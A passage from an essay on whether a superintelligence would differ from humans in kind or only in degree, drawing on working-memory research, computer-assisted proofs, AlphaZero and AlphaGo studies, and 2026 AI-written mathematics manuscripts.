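It remains a real coincidence that the step that allows a species to ask the question should also be the last one. Defenders of the argument can reply that the two go together because language is general, as Hanson holds, or because explanation is, as Deutsch holds. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a LessWrong post, argues that anything that acts in the world has to model a world bigger than its own mind, so it has to use abstractions, as when people think about a market rather than each trader. It can't know in advance which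 abstractions it will need, so it has to be able to handle any of them. The post concludes that general intelligence is either present or absent, and that humans have it, with working memory limiting only how much they can think about at once.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "any of them". Wolves and bees act successfully in a world bigger than their minds using a limited set of abstractions, so acting successfully doesn't require a complete set. People have a much larger set than wolves, but the post gives no separate reason to think it is complete. Its comparison with Turing-completeness doesn't supply one, because chimpanzee brains are probably Turing-complete too.

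In the same post, the writer accepts the threshold but still fears an AI that crosses it. The writer expects that such an AI would soon outmatch humanity, because equally general minds can differ greatly in computing power and skill.

### What comes after dogs and humans?

People who reject the comparison with apes often say that it has no content. "It will be to us as we are to dogs" resembles the puzzle "3 is to 6 as 6 is to what?", which has no single answer, since doubling gives 12 and adding three gives 9. To complete the comparison, we have to say which relation between humans and dogs, or humans and chimpanzees, we mean.

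| What separates humans from chimpanzees | What would stand to humans in the same way |
|---|---|
| A brain about three and a half times as large | A brain of some 4.7 litres, roughly the size of an elephant's |
| Trying out plans in the head, much faster than evolution can try them on animals | Trying out plans much faster still |
| Techniques that build up over generations | Nothing, because ours already build up |
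| A language with no limit on its sentences | Nothing, because ours already has none |

Vinge used the second relation. In his 1993 essay, he argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can ask "what if" in their heads, and that machines running such simulations faster still would be as different from us as we are from animals. This reading gives the comparison a clear answer, but the gap it describes is one of degree. Vinge saw this difficulty, and also said that a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight.

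This reply is right that two points are too few to establish a ladder. The popular scale from rats to Einstein suggests more points than there are, and Vinding argues that it also gets the distances wrong. In chess, a beginner's rating is around 300, about 2,500 points below Magnus Carlsen's, while Carlsen's is only about 700 points below the estimated rating of the best possible player. Computers took more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had come to think the range from "village idiot" to Einstein was a little broader than he used to believe, because Go programs took a couple of years to cross the professional range.

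The chess figures partly reflect a limit in the game itself, though. Nobody can play better than perfectly, so ratings have to bunch up near the top, and rating lists on which programs play only each other already go above 3,600. Science has no known equivalent of perfect play that people could be close to.

Kevin Kelly, who helped to found the magazine Wired, rejects the idea that minds can be ranked on a ladder. Kelly (2017) describes intelligence as a "combinatorial continuum", a mixture of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and memory, each of which comes in degrees. He compares minds to symphonies that differ in their instruments as well as in their loudness. This is a good reason not to expect a single next step above humans, but it isn't a reason to think that humans already have every kind of thinking. A mind with a kind of thinking that we couldn't acquire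 would be above us in kind, even if there is no ladder.

Unlike any ape, we can at least propose particular abilities that a mind might have and we might lack, and then check whether time, teaching or tools would give them to us.

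## Writing, notation and computers as extensions of human thought

Deutsch claims that people can augment their speed and memory with tools until they match any other entity. The best evidence so far is what people have done with paper and computers. Vinding counts technology that builds up over generations as half of the threshold. How much tools can extend human thought depends on which of the brain's limits they remove, and psychologists have measured some of those limits.

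### How much people can hold in mind

In 1956 George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) argued that this number is too high because people group items together. Someone who hears the letters f, b, i, c, b, s, i, b, m, i, r, s can repeat all twelve if they notice FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS, because they then have only four things to remember. Cowan calls such a group a chunk, a set of concepts with strong links to each other and weak links to whatever else the person has in mind.

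To count chunks, an experimenter has to stop people from forming new ones, either by showing them too much at once to rehearse or by making them repeat a single word aloud while they study a list. Cowan reviewed many such experiments and found an average limit of about four chunks, with individuals ranging from two to six. He thinks the limit is on how much people can attend to at once. Other psychologists think that items simply fade, or that each task has its own limit, so the exact number is less certain than the fact that it is small. A later review, *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults.

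Holding four things in mind is easier than working out how they affect each other. Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They gave 30 academics bar graphs of invented data, each with an incomplete description to fill in. If a graph shows that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, then freshness and flavour interact. If the difference in the strength of that preference is larger when the cakes have icing, three variables interact. The participants were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. One comment about the four-way problems, reported in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

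The participants had the graphs in front of them, so their trouble was relating the data, not remembering it. Halford concluded that we couldn't understand a world with five dimensions. That goes too far, because we can work out that a five-dimensional cube has 32 corners the same way we found the 16 corners of a tesseract.

People can also calculate a five-way interaction on paper. Five variables with two values each give 32 bars. Subtracting the bars in pairs leaves 16 differences, and subtracting those in pairs leaves 8, then 4, 2 and 1. After 31 subtractions, the last number shows how strong the interaction is. People never have to think about more than two numbers at a time, but they may still be unable to think about the interaction as a whole.

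### Multiplying 347 by 86

Long multiplication shows how paper helps. At school, children learn to calculate 347 × 86 by working out 347 × 6 and 347 × 80 and adding the results. Someone who does this in their head has to remember the following at the start of each step:

| Step | What they have to remember | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 7 = 42 | 347 and 86 | 5 |
| 6 × 4 + 4 = 28 | 347, 86, the 2 already found, the carried 4 | 7 |
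| 6 × 3 + 2 = 20 | 347, 86, the 82 already found, the carried 2 | 8 |
| 8 × 7 = 56 | 347, 8, and the first result, 2,082 | 8 |
| 8 × 4 + 5 = 37 | 34, 8, 2,082, the 6 already found, the carried 5 | 9 |
| 8 × 3 + 3 = 27 | 3, 8, 2,082, the 76 already found, the carried 3 | 9 |
| 2,082 + 27,760 = 29,842 | 2,082 and 27,760 | 9 |

They also have to remember which step they are on. With paper, someone doing the fifth step looks at the 8 and the 4, remembers that their product is 32, adds the carried 5 and writes down a 7. They hold two or three small numbers in mind for a couple of seconds and can forget everything else, because it is on the page.

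In *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory*, Furst and Hitch (2000) measured this effect with 30 students who added pairs of three-digit numbers. Students got about 10 percent of the sums wrong when the numbers stayed on the screen. Those who saw the numbers for only four seconds got 16 percent wrong, and 32 percent if they had to keep saying "the" while they worked. Saying "the" made no difference when the numbers stayed visible. This suggests that students remembered the digits by repeating them silently, and didn't need to when they could still see them. When the numbers disappeared, the most common identifiable mistake was forgetting to carry, as in 245 + 162 = 307.

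A better method can also reduce the load. For example, 347 × 86 is 350 × 86 minus 3 × 86, or 30,100 − 258. Many people could do that without paper.

### Larger chunks and better numerals

Practice can make chunks much larger without much changing how many things a person can hold in mind at once. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes a man who, like most people, could at first repeat about seven digits. After 264 sessions over two years, he could repeat 82. The highest number reported before was around 20. He was a keen runner and remembered digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. The researchers taught his system to a second man, who reached 68 digits. But when they gave the first man consonants instead of digits, he could repeat only about six.

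After looking at a position from a game for five to ten seconds, chess masters can rebuild almost all of it, while beginners remember three or four pieces. If the pieces are in random places, the masters do as badly as everyone else.

Cowan says that chunks could in theory keep growing without limit, because an existing chunk takes up only one place however large it is. But to form a new chunk quickly, a person has to attend to all its parts at once, so it can have only about four.

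Notation can turn many things into one chunk. Physicists write the ten equations of Einstein's theory of gravity as a single line in tensor notation, and someone who knows the notation can think about all ten together.

Numerals also affect how much work the head has to do. Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, divide the multiplication of two parts of a number into five steps. For the 40 in 347 and the 80 in 86, the steps are:

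1. Find the power of ten in each (both are tens).
2. Combine the powers (tens times tens makes hundreds).
3. Find the basic digits (4 and 8).
4. Multiply them (32).
5. Attach the power (32 hundreds, or 3,200).

With our numerals, a digit's position shows its power of ten, so a person can do steps 1, 2 and 5 by looking at the columns and writing in the right one. The ancient Greeks wrote 40 as μ and 80 as π. Nothing about μ shows that it means four tens, so a Greek had to do all five steps in his head.

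Our numerals make multiplication easier, but the Greeks could multiply any numbers that we can. Zhang and Norman (1995), in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems*, conclude that complex tasks such as multiplication depend on combining information in the mind with information on the page. For Deutsch this is encouraging, because simple changes to what people write down have greatly increased what they can do with the same brains.

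### What paper leaves in the head

Paper can store any amount of information, but people still have to read it. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about ten bits a second, even though their senses take in about a billion. An ordinary laptop moves hundreds of billions of bits a second between its memory and its processor. A person with a library can therefore reach only a tiny part of it at a time, unlike a computer that has the same books in memory.

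The reader also has to put the parts of an argument together. Suppose a proof has sixty steps, and each depends on two earlier ones. With the proof on paper, a student can check it by looking at three lines at a time. At the end she knows that the conclusion follows, but she may not understand why it is true. For that, she has to go back over the proof until the sixty steps become a few main ideas, and paper can't do that for her.

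A person may be able to understand a large subject in stages. If each idea has four parts, each of those has four parts of its own, and so on, ten levels cover about a million details. Someone who understood each idea in terms of its four parts could then understand the whole subject by moving up and down the levels. This would work for any subject that can be divided this way.

Herbert Simon, who worked with Chase on the chess experiments, argued in 1962 that most complex systems in nature divide up like this, because things that evolve from stable smaller parts are more likely to last. He added that if some important systems don't, we may largely fail to notice or understand them. In Halford's five-way problems, the experimenters deliberately made the variables hard to consider separately. Nobody knows how often the variables in natural systems are also hard to separate.

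### Proofs that nobody can read

Computers can handle arguments too long for anyone to read, and mathematicians have used them to prove some famous theorems. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by computer in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours, considered one with the fewest regions, and showed that it could not exist.

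That map can't contain a region with only three neighbours. If it did, we could merge the region into one of its neighbours, and four colours would be enough for the new map because it has fewer regions. We could then put the region back and give it a colour that none of its three neighbours uses. Four colours would then be enough for the original map, which was supposed to need five.

Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. A computer took about 1,200 hours to check that such a map couldn't contain any.

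The Kepler conjecture is that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with help from Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 percent certain that the proof was correct but couldn't check all the calculations. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof so that a program could check every inference, and his team finished in 2014. Georges Gonthier had done the same for the four-colour theorem by 2005.

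In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that can be the sides of a right-angled triangle. The problem was whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. We can do this for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. There are about 10^2355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers. The researchers reduced the problem to about a trillion cases, which a supercomputer worked through in two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes. A person reading sixteen hours a day would need about 4,800 lifetimes to read that much ordinary text.

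The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changes what we mean by "proof", and that we know the theorem partly by experiment. He thought mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning that they could go through it and see for themselves that it works, but nobody could do this with Appel and Haken's proof. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a great genius so much that they accept a result as proved whenever he says it is. He thought that appealing to a computer looks much the same, except that engineering and physics give us reasons to trust the computer. People would be in a similar position if a superintelligence gave them theorems without proofs they could follow.

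Paul Teller replied in 1980 that whether people can survey a proof affects how they check it, but not whether it is a proof. On this view, computers extend people's ability to check, just as paper does. Later work by Hales and Gonthier supports Teller, because the core of a program that checks formal proofs can be a few hundred lines long. Someone can read those lines and the statement of the theorem, and trust the result without reading the rest.

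That gives them good reason to believe a theorem is true, but it doesn't explain why. The mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem came less from doubts about its truth than from a wish to understand it.

Mathematicians understand a lot about why four colours are enough for any flat map. They know the strategy of the proof, and they can explain why it breaks down for maps on the surface of a doughnut, some of which need seven colours. A flat map always has a region with five neighbours or fewer, but on a doughnut every region can have six.

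Much less is known about why the colouring stops at 7,825. That number is the longest side in seven triples, one of which is 625, 7,800 and 7,825. However we colour the smaller numbers without breaking the rule, the other two numbers will both be red in at least one of these triples and both blue in another, so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. The only known explanation of why this always happens is a check of all the cases.

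This might mean that people haven't found the right idea, or that there isn't one. Logicians have proved that some theorems have short statements but no short proof, which limits any mind, including a superintelligence. A mind with a much larger working memory could go through a trillion cases more quickly, but it isn't obvious that it would have an explanation people lack.

### Whose understanding is it?

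Deutsch could say that Heule and his colleagues solved the problem, using a computer as a tool. But if the computer did most of the reasoning, we can ask whether the understanding belongs to the people, the computer or both together.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the information he needs in a notebook. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address. Inga, who has a normal memory, simply remembers it. Clark and Chalmers said that Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she remembered. Their principle is that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also count it as thinking when it happens outside. They added conditions, which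 Otto's notebook meets because he always has it with him, can easily find things in it, and trusts it without checking.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of that mind. They joked that, on Clark's view, a pencil could think that two and two are four because a mathematician was holding it. They also argued that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people assign it, whereas thoughts have meaning without anyone assigning it. Human memory also has features that notebooks lack, such as chunking.

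The last point is weaker than it looks, because we might accept that an alien remembers things even if its memory works quite differently from ours. The first is stronger, because Clark and Chalmers do need more than a connection, which is why they added conditions. The 200-terabyte proof doesn't meet those conditions, because nobody can find what they need in it as easily as Otto finds an address.

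Even if Otto's notebook contains some of his beliefs, it may not contain any of his understanding. Suppose Otto always carries a machine that answers any question about physics, and he trusts it completely. Clark and Chalmers might say that he has true beliefs about black holes. But if he can't tell which answers depend on which others, or what would change if one of them were false, he doesn't understand black holes. The machine might understand them, or Otto and the machine might understand them together.

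The second answer is awkward for Deutsch. If someone who understands nothing can become part of a pair that understands physics, so can a chimpanzee with a machine that explains everything. Deutsch thinks there is a great difference between people and chimpanzees, so he needs the person to contribute some of the understanding. People who use computers often do, because they choose the problem and work out how to divide it into cases, but Otto contributes only the questions.

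### Can people augment themselves in time?

Deutsch's claim about augmentation also covers changes inside the head, such as faster thinking. To assess it, we need to check whether the technology would arrive in time, whether the augmented person would still be the same person, and whether AI systems would benefit from the technology first.

Nobody has yet connected a brain to a computer in a way that makes a healthy person think faster. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that a paralysed woman with electrodes in her brain could produce 62 words a minute by trying to speak, a great improvement for her but less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. Devices like this restore a lost ability by carrying words out of the brain, but they don't change how it thinks. If devices that speed up thought took centuries to arrive, that wouldn't refute Deutsch, but the delay would matter to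 anyone who had to deal with a superintelligence in the meantime.

Whether the person would survive depends on what the device does. Running the same brain faster seems safest, because a person who thought twice as fast would still have the same ideas and habits. Adding a store of facts is similar to carrying a notebook. A device that did almost all of the thinking would be more like hiring a physicist and claiming to understand physics yourself. Deutsch thinks a person is a program, so he could say the test is whether the person's own ideas grew into the new hardware or something else took over. That test seems reasonable, but it would be hard to apply when most of the new thinking took place in the added part.

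The definitions allow tools that add speed or storage, but they don't settle how to classify an increase in working memory. Halford's participants already had the data in front of them, so they needed to attend to more of it at once rather than store more. If that ability counts as memory, Deutsch is claiming that people can extend something that paper and computers have so far left almost unchanged. If extending it counts as rewriting the mind, it is more like the brain surgery that might turn an ape into a person, and people with wider attention could differ in kind from people without it. The question matters only if some ideas can't be divided into parts that fit our attention.

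An AI system could use most of the same tools sooner. It can call a calculator, search a file or run a program without eyes or fingers, and its designers can give it new hardware without surgery or years of medical trials. Suppose people get each hardware improvement five years after AI systems do. If hardware speed doubles every two years, AI systems will stay about 5.7 times as fast as people. If it doubles every three months, they will stay about a million times as fast. People would catch up after hardware came near the limits set by physics and stopped improving.

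## What people have learned from machines that outperform them

Programs play chess and Go better than any person, and in 2026 an AI model proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If people can understand whatever a better mind understands, they should be able to learn what these programs have found.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many familiar human concepts in its neural network. People and the program had apparently reached many of the same ideas independently. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked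 for ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't have.

Schut and colleagues couldn't search for these ideas by name, so they represented each concept as a set of weights. AlphaZero's network turns each position into lists of numbers, and the set has one weight for each number in a list. Multiplying the numbers by their weights and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept. Before it moves, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues searched for the smallest weights that scored the positions in its chosen continuation above those in continuations it had rated worse. For example, if the numbers were (3, 1) for a chosen position and (1, 2) for a rejected one, weights of 1 and 0 would give scores of 3 and 1.

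Weights found this way can be meaningless, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed positions illustrating it to another AI agent that didn't have it, and kept the concept only if the agent got better at similar positions. To test whether it was new, they checked that it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. According to the preprint, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), the teachability test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1 percent of the rest. At those rates, about 17 of every thousand candidates would pass both tests.

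In one of the resulting puzzles, White's queen and rooks are close to a weakened Black king, and most players would capture on that side and attack. AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say it is difficult to label such a concept without oversimplifying it.

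Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried some puzzles alone, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, for a total of 36 to 48 puzzles. One grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves beforehand and 42 percent afterwards. The others improved from 33 to 58 percent, 25 to 42 percent, and 38 to 44 percent. The smallest gain equals one extra right answer in sixteen, so it could easily be luck.

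The study had no comparison group, so the larger gains are hard to interpret. After seeing a dozen solutions like the queen's retreat, a grandmaster might simply learn to distrust the obvious attacking move and score higher without grasping the particular concept. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves for unrelated concepts would have shown how much of the gain came from this distrust. The grandmasters' comments did suggest that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and present it as a proof of concept.

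Taken at face value, the result supports Deutsch, because a difference that teaching can remove is one of degree. In a few sittings, strong players learned from examples some of the ideas that human players had apparently missed for centuries.

But the researchers chose these concepts because they were teachable. The 97.6 percent they discarded may be mostly noise, or may include ideas too complicated to learn from a few examples. Nobody tried teaching any of it to a person. The method also finds only concepts that a weighted sum can capture. So the study shows that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not what share.

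Other work hints that the share might not be large. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent. They describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". A more mundane explanation is that the deeper layers are used to choose a move, which no longer requires a record of whether a knight is well placed.

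Chess is also a poor test for a gap in kind. The game is finite, so even if all four grandmasters had learned nothing, Deutsch could have said that they just needed more time.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go, and within about a year several programs were stronger than any person. Lee said the match made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measures how the whole profession changed, using 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021.

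Researchers used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to score each move players made. If KataGo's best move gave a player a 54 percent chance of winning and the player's own move gave 51 percent, the player's move scored 100 − 3 = 97. The average score changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and then rose sharply.

Players also became more inventive. Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. After 2016, that move came earlier. Before the programs arrived, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, leaving a gap of only about 0.09 points.

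The obvious worry is that professionals had just memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways:

- About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's choice. When they left these out, the remaining moves had still improved.
- By move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players can't be reciting. Moves 21 to 50 improved too.
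- Players' replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from the program's line.
- New moves came earlier even among moves that differed from KataGo's.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if they had come before 2016. Human play after 2016 looked just as novel.

The replies to unexpected moves are the best evidence of understanding, because a player who has only memorised a line can't rely on memory when the opponent leaves it. But a player could go beyond memorised lines and still not understand the moves. A professional might learn from the programs that invading a corner early is usually good, and apply the rule in new positions without knowing why it works. KataGo also shows several good moves for each position, so a player could remember its second choice and count as having differed from it. The study also compares play before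 and after the programs arrived, which can't prove that they caused the change. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty itself made the play better.

People improved but did not catch up with the machines. In 2018 the Go program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then one of the strongest players in the world, despite his two-stone head start. This is a gap in performance by the definitions used here, and people can learn from a better player for years without closing it.

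### 722 manuscripts

A Go program shows which move is better, but the player has to work out why. A proof is supposed to contain the reasons, so learning from a machine should be easier in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written, in a release called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Here it matters more whether mathematicians can learn from the model than whether it created knowledge in Deutsch's sense.

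The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results from roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. By the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, which averaged about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts present arguments in words and symbols, unlike the 200-terabyte check of cases for Pythagorean triples.

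About 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every inference. More than 200 others depend on human readers to check them, and OpenAI concedes that some of these may contain errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and affected the two related ones, and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some to have serious mistakes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

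A mistake in one result can spread to others that depend on it. One 62-page manuscript claims to settle whether any procedure could tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The manuscript relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote.

The most admired result does have a Lean proof. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Under the Riemann hypothesis, every zero that matters has real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, where mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver. The standard estimate of the number of primes below x is therefore wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, that bound is about 10^21, and the Riemann hypothesis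 would lower it to about 10^12. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says a human who had done this would get a Fields Medal, "no questions asked".

### Checking, following and using a proof

A person can check a proof without understanding it, and understand it without being able to use its ideas. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so if this holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. A student can check each step and still wonder why odd numbers make squares. She understands the proof when she sees that 2n + 1 tiles form an L that fits around two sides of an n × n square to make the next square. She can use the idea if she applies it to cubes and finds that the layers 1, 7, 19 and 37 add up to 4³.

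Lean's check establishes the intended theorem only if the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. For the zeta result, the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so a specialist can read it and be confident of the theorem without opening the 199-page paper. Leech and colleagues point out that nobody had confirmed this match for the release as a whole. Writing a proof in Lean is also a large job, which Epoch AI, a research institute, describes as essentially a separate project from finding the proof.

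Mathematicians have had more trouble following a recent proof by an OpenAI model. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find it and 17 more to formalise it in Lean and verify it. Nearly two months later mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Meanwhile, a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge had shown that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the paper, so someone who works through the paper is not following the argument that the computer checked. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

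Reactions to the October papers vary. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found a solution to one of his favourite problems among them and couldn't make sense of it. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he had looked at cited other people's work better.

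Bad writing explains much of these readers' trouble, so the trouble doesn't show that the ideas are beyond them. The number theorist Frank Calegari thinks the papers contain some outstanding ideas but are badly written, according to News.at's *Mathematik und KI*, which describes his guest post on Terence Tao's blog. People edited the zeta paper to make it readable, and specialists have had more success with it. Leech and colleagues were able to identify its ingredients as a new sieve (a technique for counting primes by striking out multiples) and a way to make two existing methods work together. Calegari called the theorem a strong intermediate result that nobody imagined anyone would prove without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Although the theorem was a shock, number theorists could recognise its ingredients.

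In August, OpenAI published ten results from its model Astra. Experts went through the nearly 250 pages within days, and Scientific American reports that they traced two of the most exciting results to ideas already in the human literature and were annoyed that these weren't cited. This means that Astra reached those two results partly with human concepts, which makes them easier for people to absorb. A mind with concepts of its own might be harder to learn from, but these papers don't show how much harder.

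There is also some evidence that people are using the ideas. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says this has already inspired further work, though OpenAI has an interest in saying so. Leech and colleagues cite a follow-up to the zeta result too. But a follow-up can take a theorem as given, and many will, since many published results begin by assuming something about the zeros. A mathematician can use the zeta theorem this way after reading nine lines, much as an engineer uses a formula from a handbook. Only work that adapts the method to a new problem would show that people have learned its ideas.

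### A growing pile of unread proofs

People might not have time to understand all of these papers, even if they were able to. If each paper took a specialist a month, the October release would take one specialist about 60 years. A thousand specialists could finish it within a month, but many of the topics have only a few dozen specialists, who would have to stop all their other work.

Human mathematics has had this problem before. In the 1980s, mathematicians announced the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, but they needed about two more decades to complete the proof. Calegari notes that interest in the field fell afterwards, although rich questions remained.

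Machines can add new results much faster. At three hours an attempt and one success in ten attempts, a single copy of the model running continuously would produce about 290 results a year, and a company can run many copies as long as it has good problems to give them. On 26 October OpenAI announced solutions to three more famous problems. The proof for one of them, about the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe particles, is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is withholding it while five physicists decide what to do with it. People are also using AI in their own papers. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August.

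Suppose machines produce ten proofs a day and mathematicians come to understand one a day, in order of arrival. They would eventually understand every proof, so none is beyond people in principle, and the gap is one of degree. But they would reach the last proof of the first year nine years after it appeared, and the last proof of the tenth year ninety years after. Deutsch's claim would be true, but most of the existing proofs would not yet be understood by any living person.

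Mathematicians would pick the proofs that seemed most useful rather than read them in order, and they could ask AI systems to write better explanations. Calegari wants journals to give more weight to exposition and to make authors say why a result is interesting. OpenAI says it will pay for workshops on understanding the results. If explanations became easier to produce as quickly as proofs did, the queue of proofs might matter much less, although each reader would still have to understand them.

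A few more years of AI-produced proofs could test Deutsch's claim better than chess has. Specialists may study a correct, well-written proof for years and still not understand why the theorem is true. That alone would prove little, because some theorems may have no short explanation for any mind to find. It would be more worrying for the claim if other AI systems kept adapting the proof's method to new problems, while the specialists could check each new theorem but never predict which problem the method would work on next.

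## Capacities a mind beyond ours might have

Anyone who expects a superintelligence to differ from us in kind should be able to say what it would have that we lack. Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that speed alone would not be enough, since a dog's mind running at high speed would gain no human insight in a thousand years.

Vinge called a mind like ours running on faster hardware "weak superhumanity". If it ran a million times faster than the people outside, it would live through about 19,000 years in a week, and he expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He thought "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different, but found it hard to say exactly how.

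The world's dogs, some 700 million of them, together live through more than a thousand years every minute, and none has produced a theorem. Nobody can observe a single dog for that long, and the comparison isn't exact, because separate dogs can't pool what they learn, while one long-lived dog could remember. But a fifteen-year-old dog doesn't seem much closer to an insight than a three-year-old one.

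Deutsch would agree about the dog, because he thinks dogs can't explain anything at any speed. The thought experiment shows that speed can't replace an ability a mind lacks, but it gives no evidence that people lack such an ability.

Vinge wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like "a repeating tape loop than a person". That may be true of one person, but humanity has had much the same brains for more than 200,000 years and hasn't started repeating itself, because each generation adds new people and better books.

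### Speed, collective and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes his estimate that an emulated brain running at ten thousand times normal speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence, according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current system across many general fields. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes a quality superintelligence as one that can do intellectual tasks people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster or better at the tasks they can do.

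Collectives do best at work that divides into parts. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among n workers, they finish it 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one worker would. When nine-tenths of the job can be divided, a thousand workers finish it about 9.9 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish it ten times as fast. A single mind that thinks a thousand times faster avoids this limit because it also speeds up the part that can't be divided.

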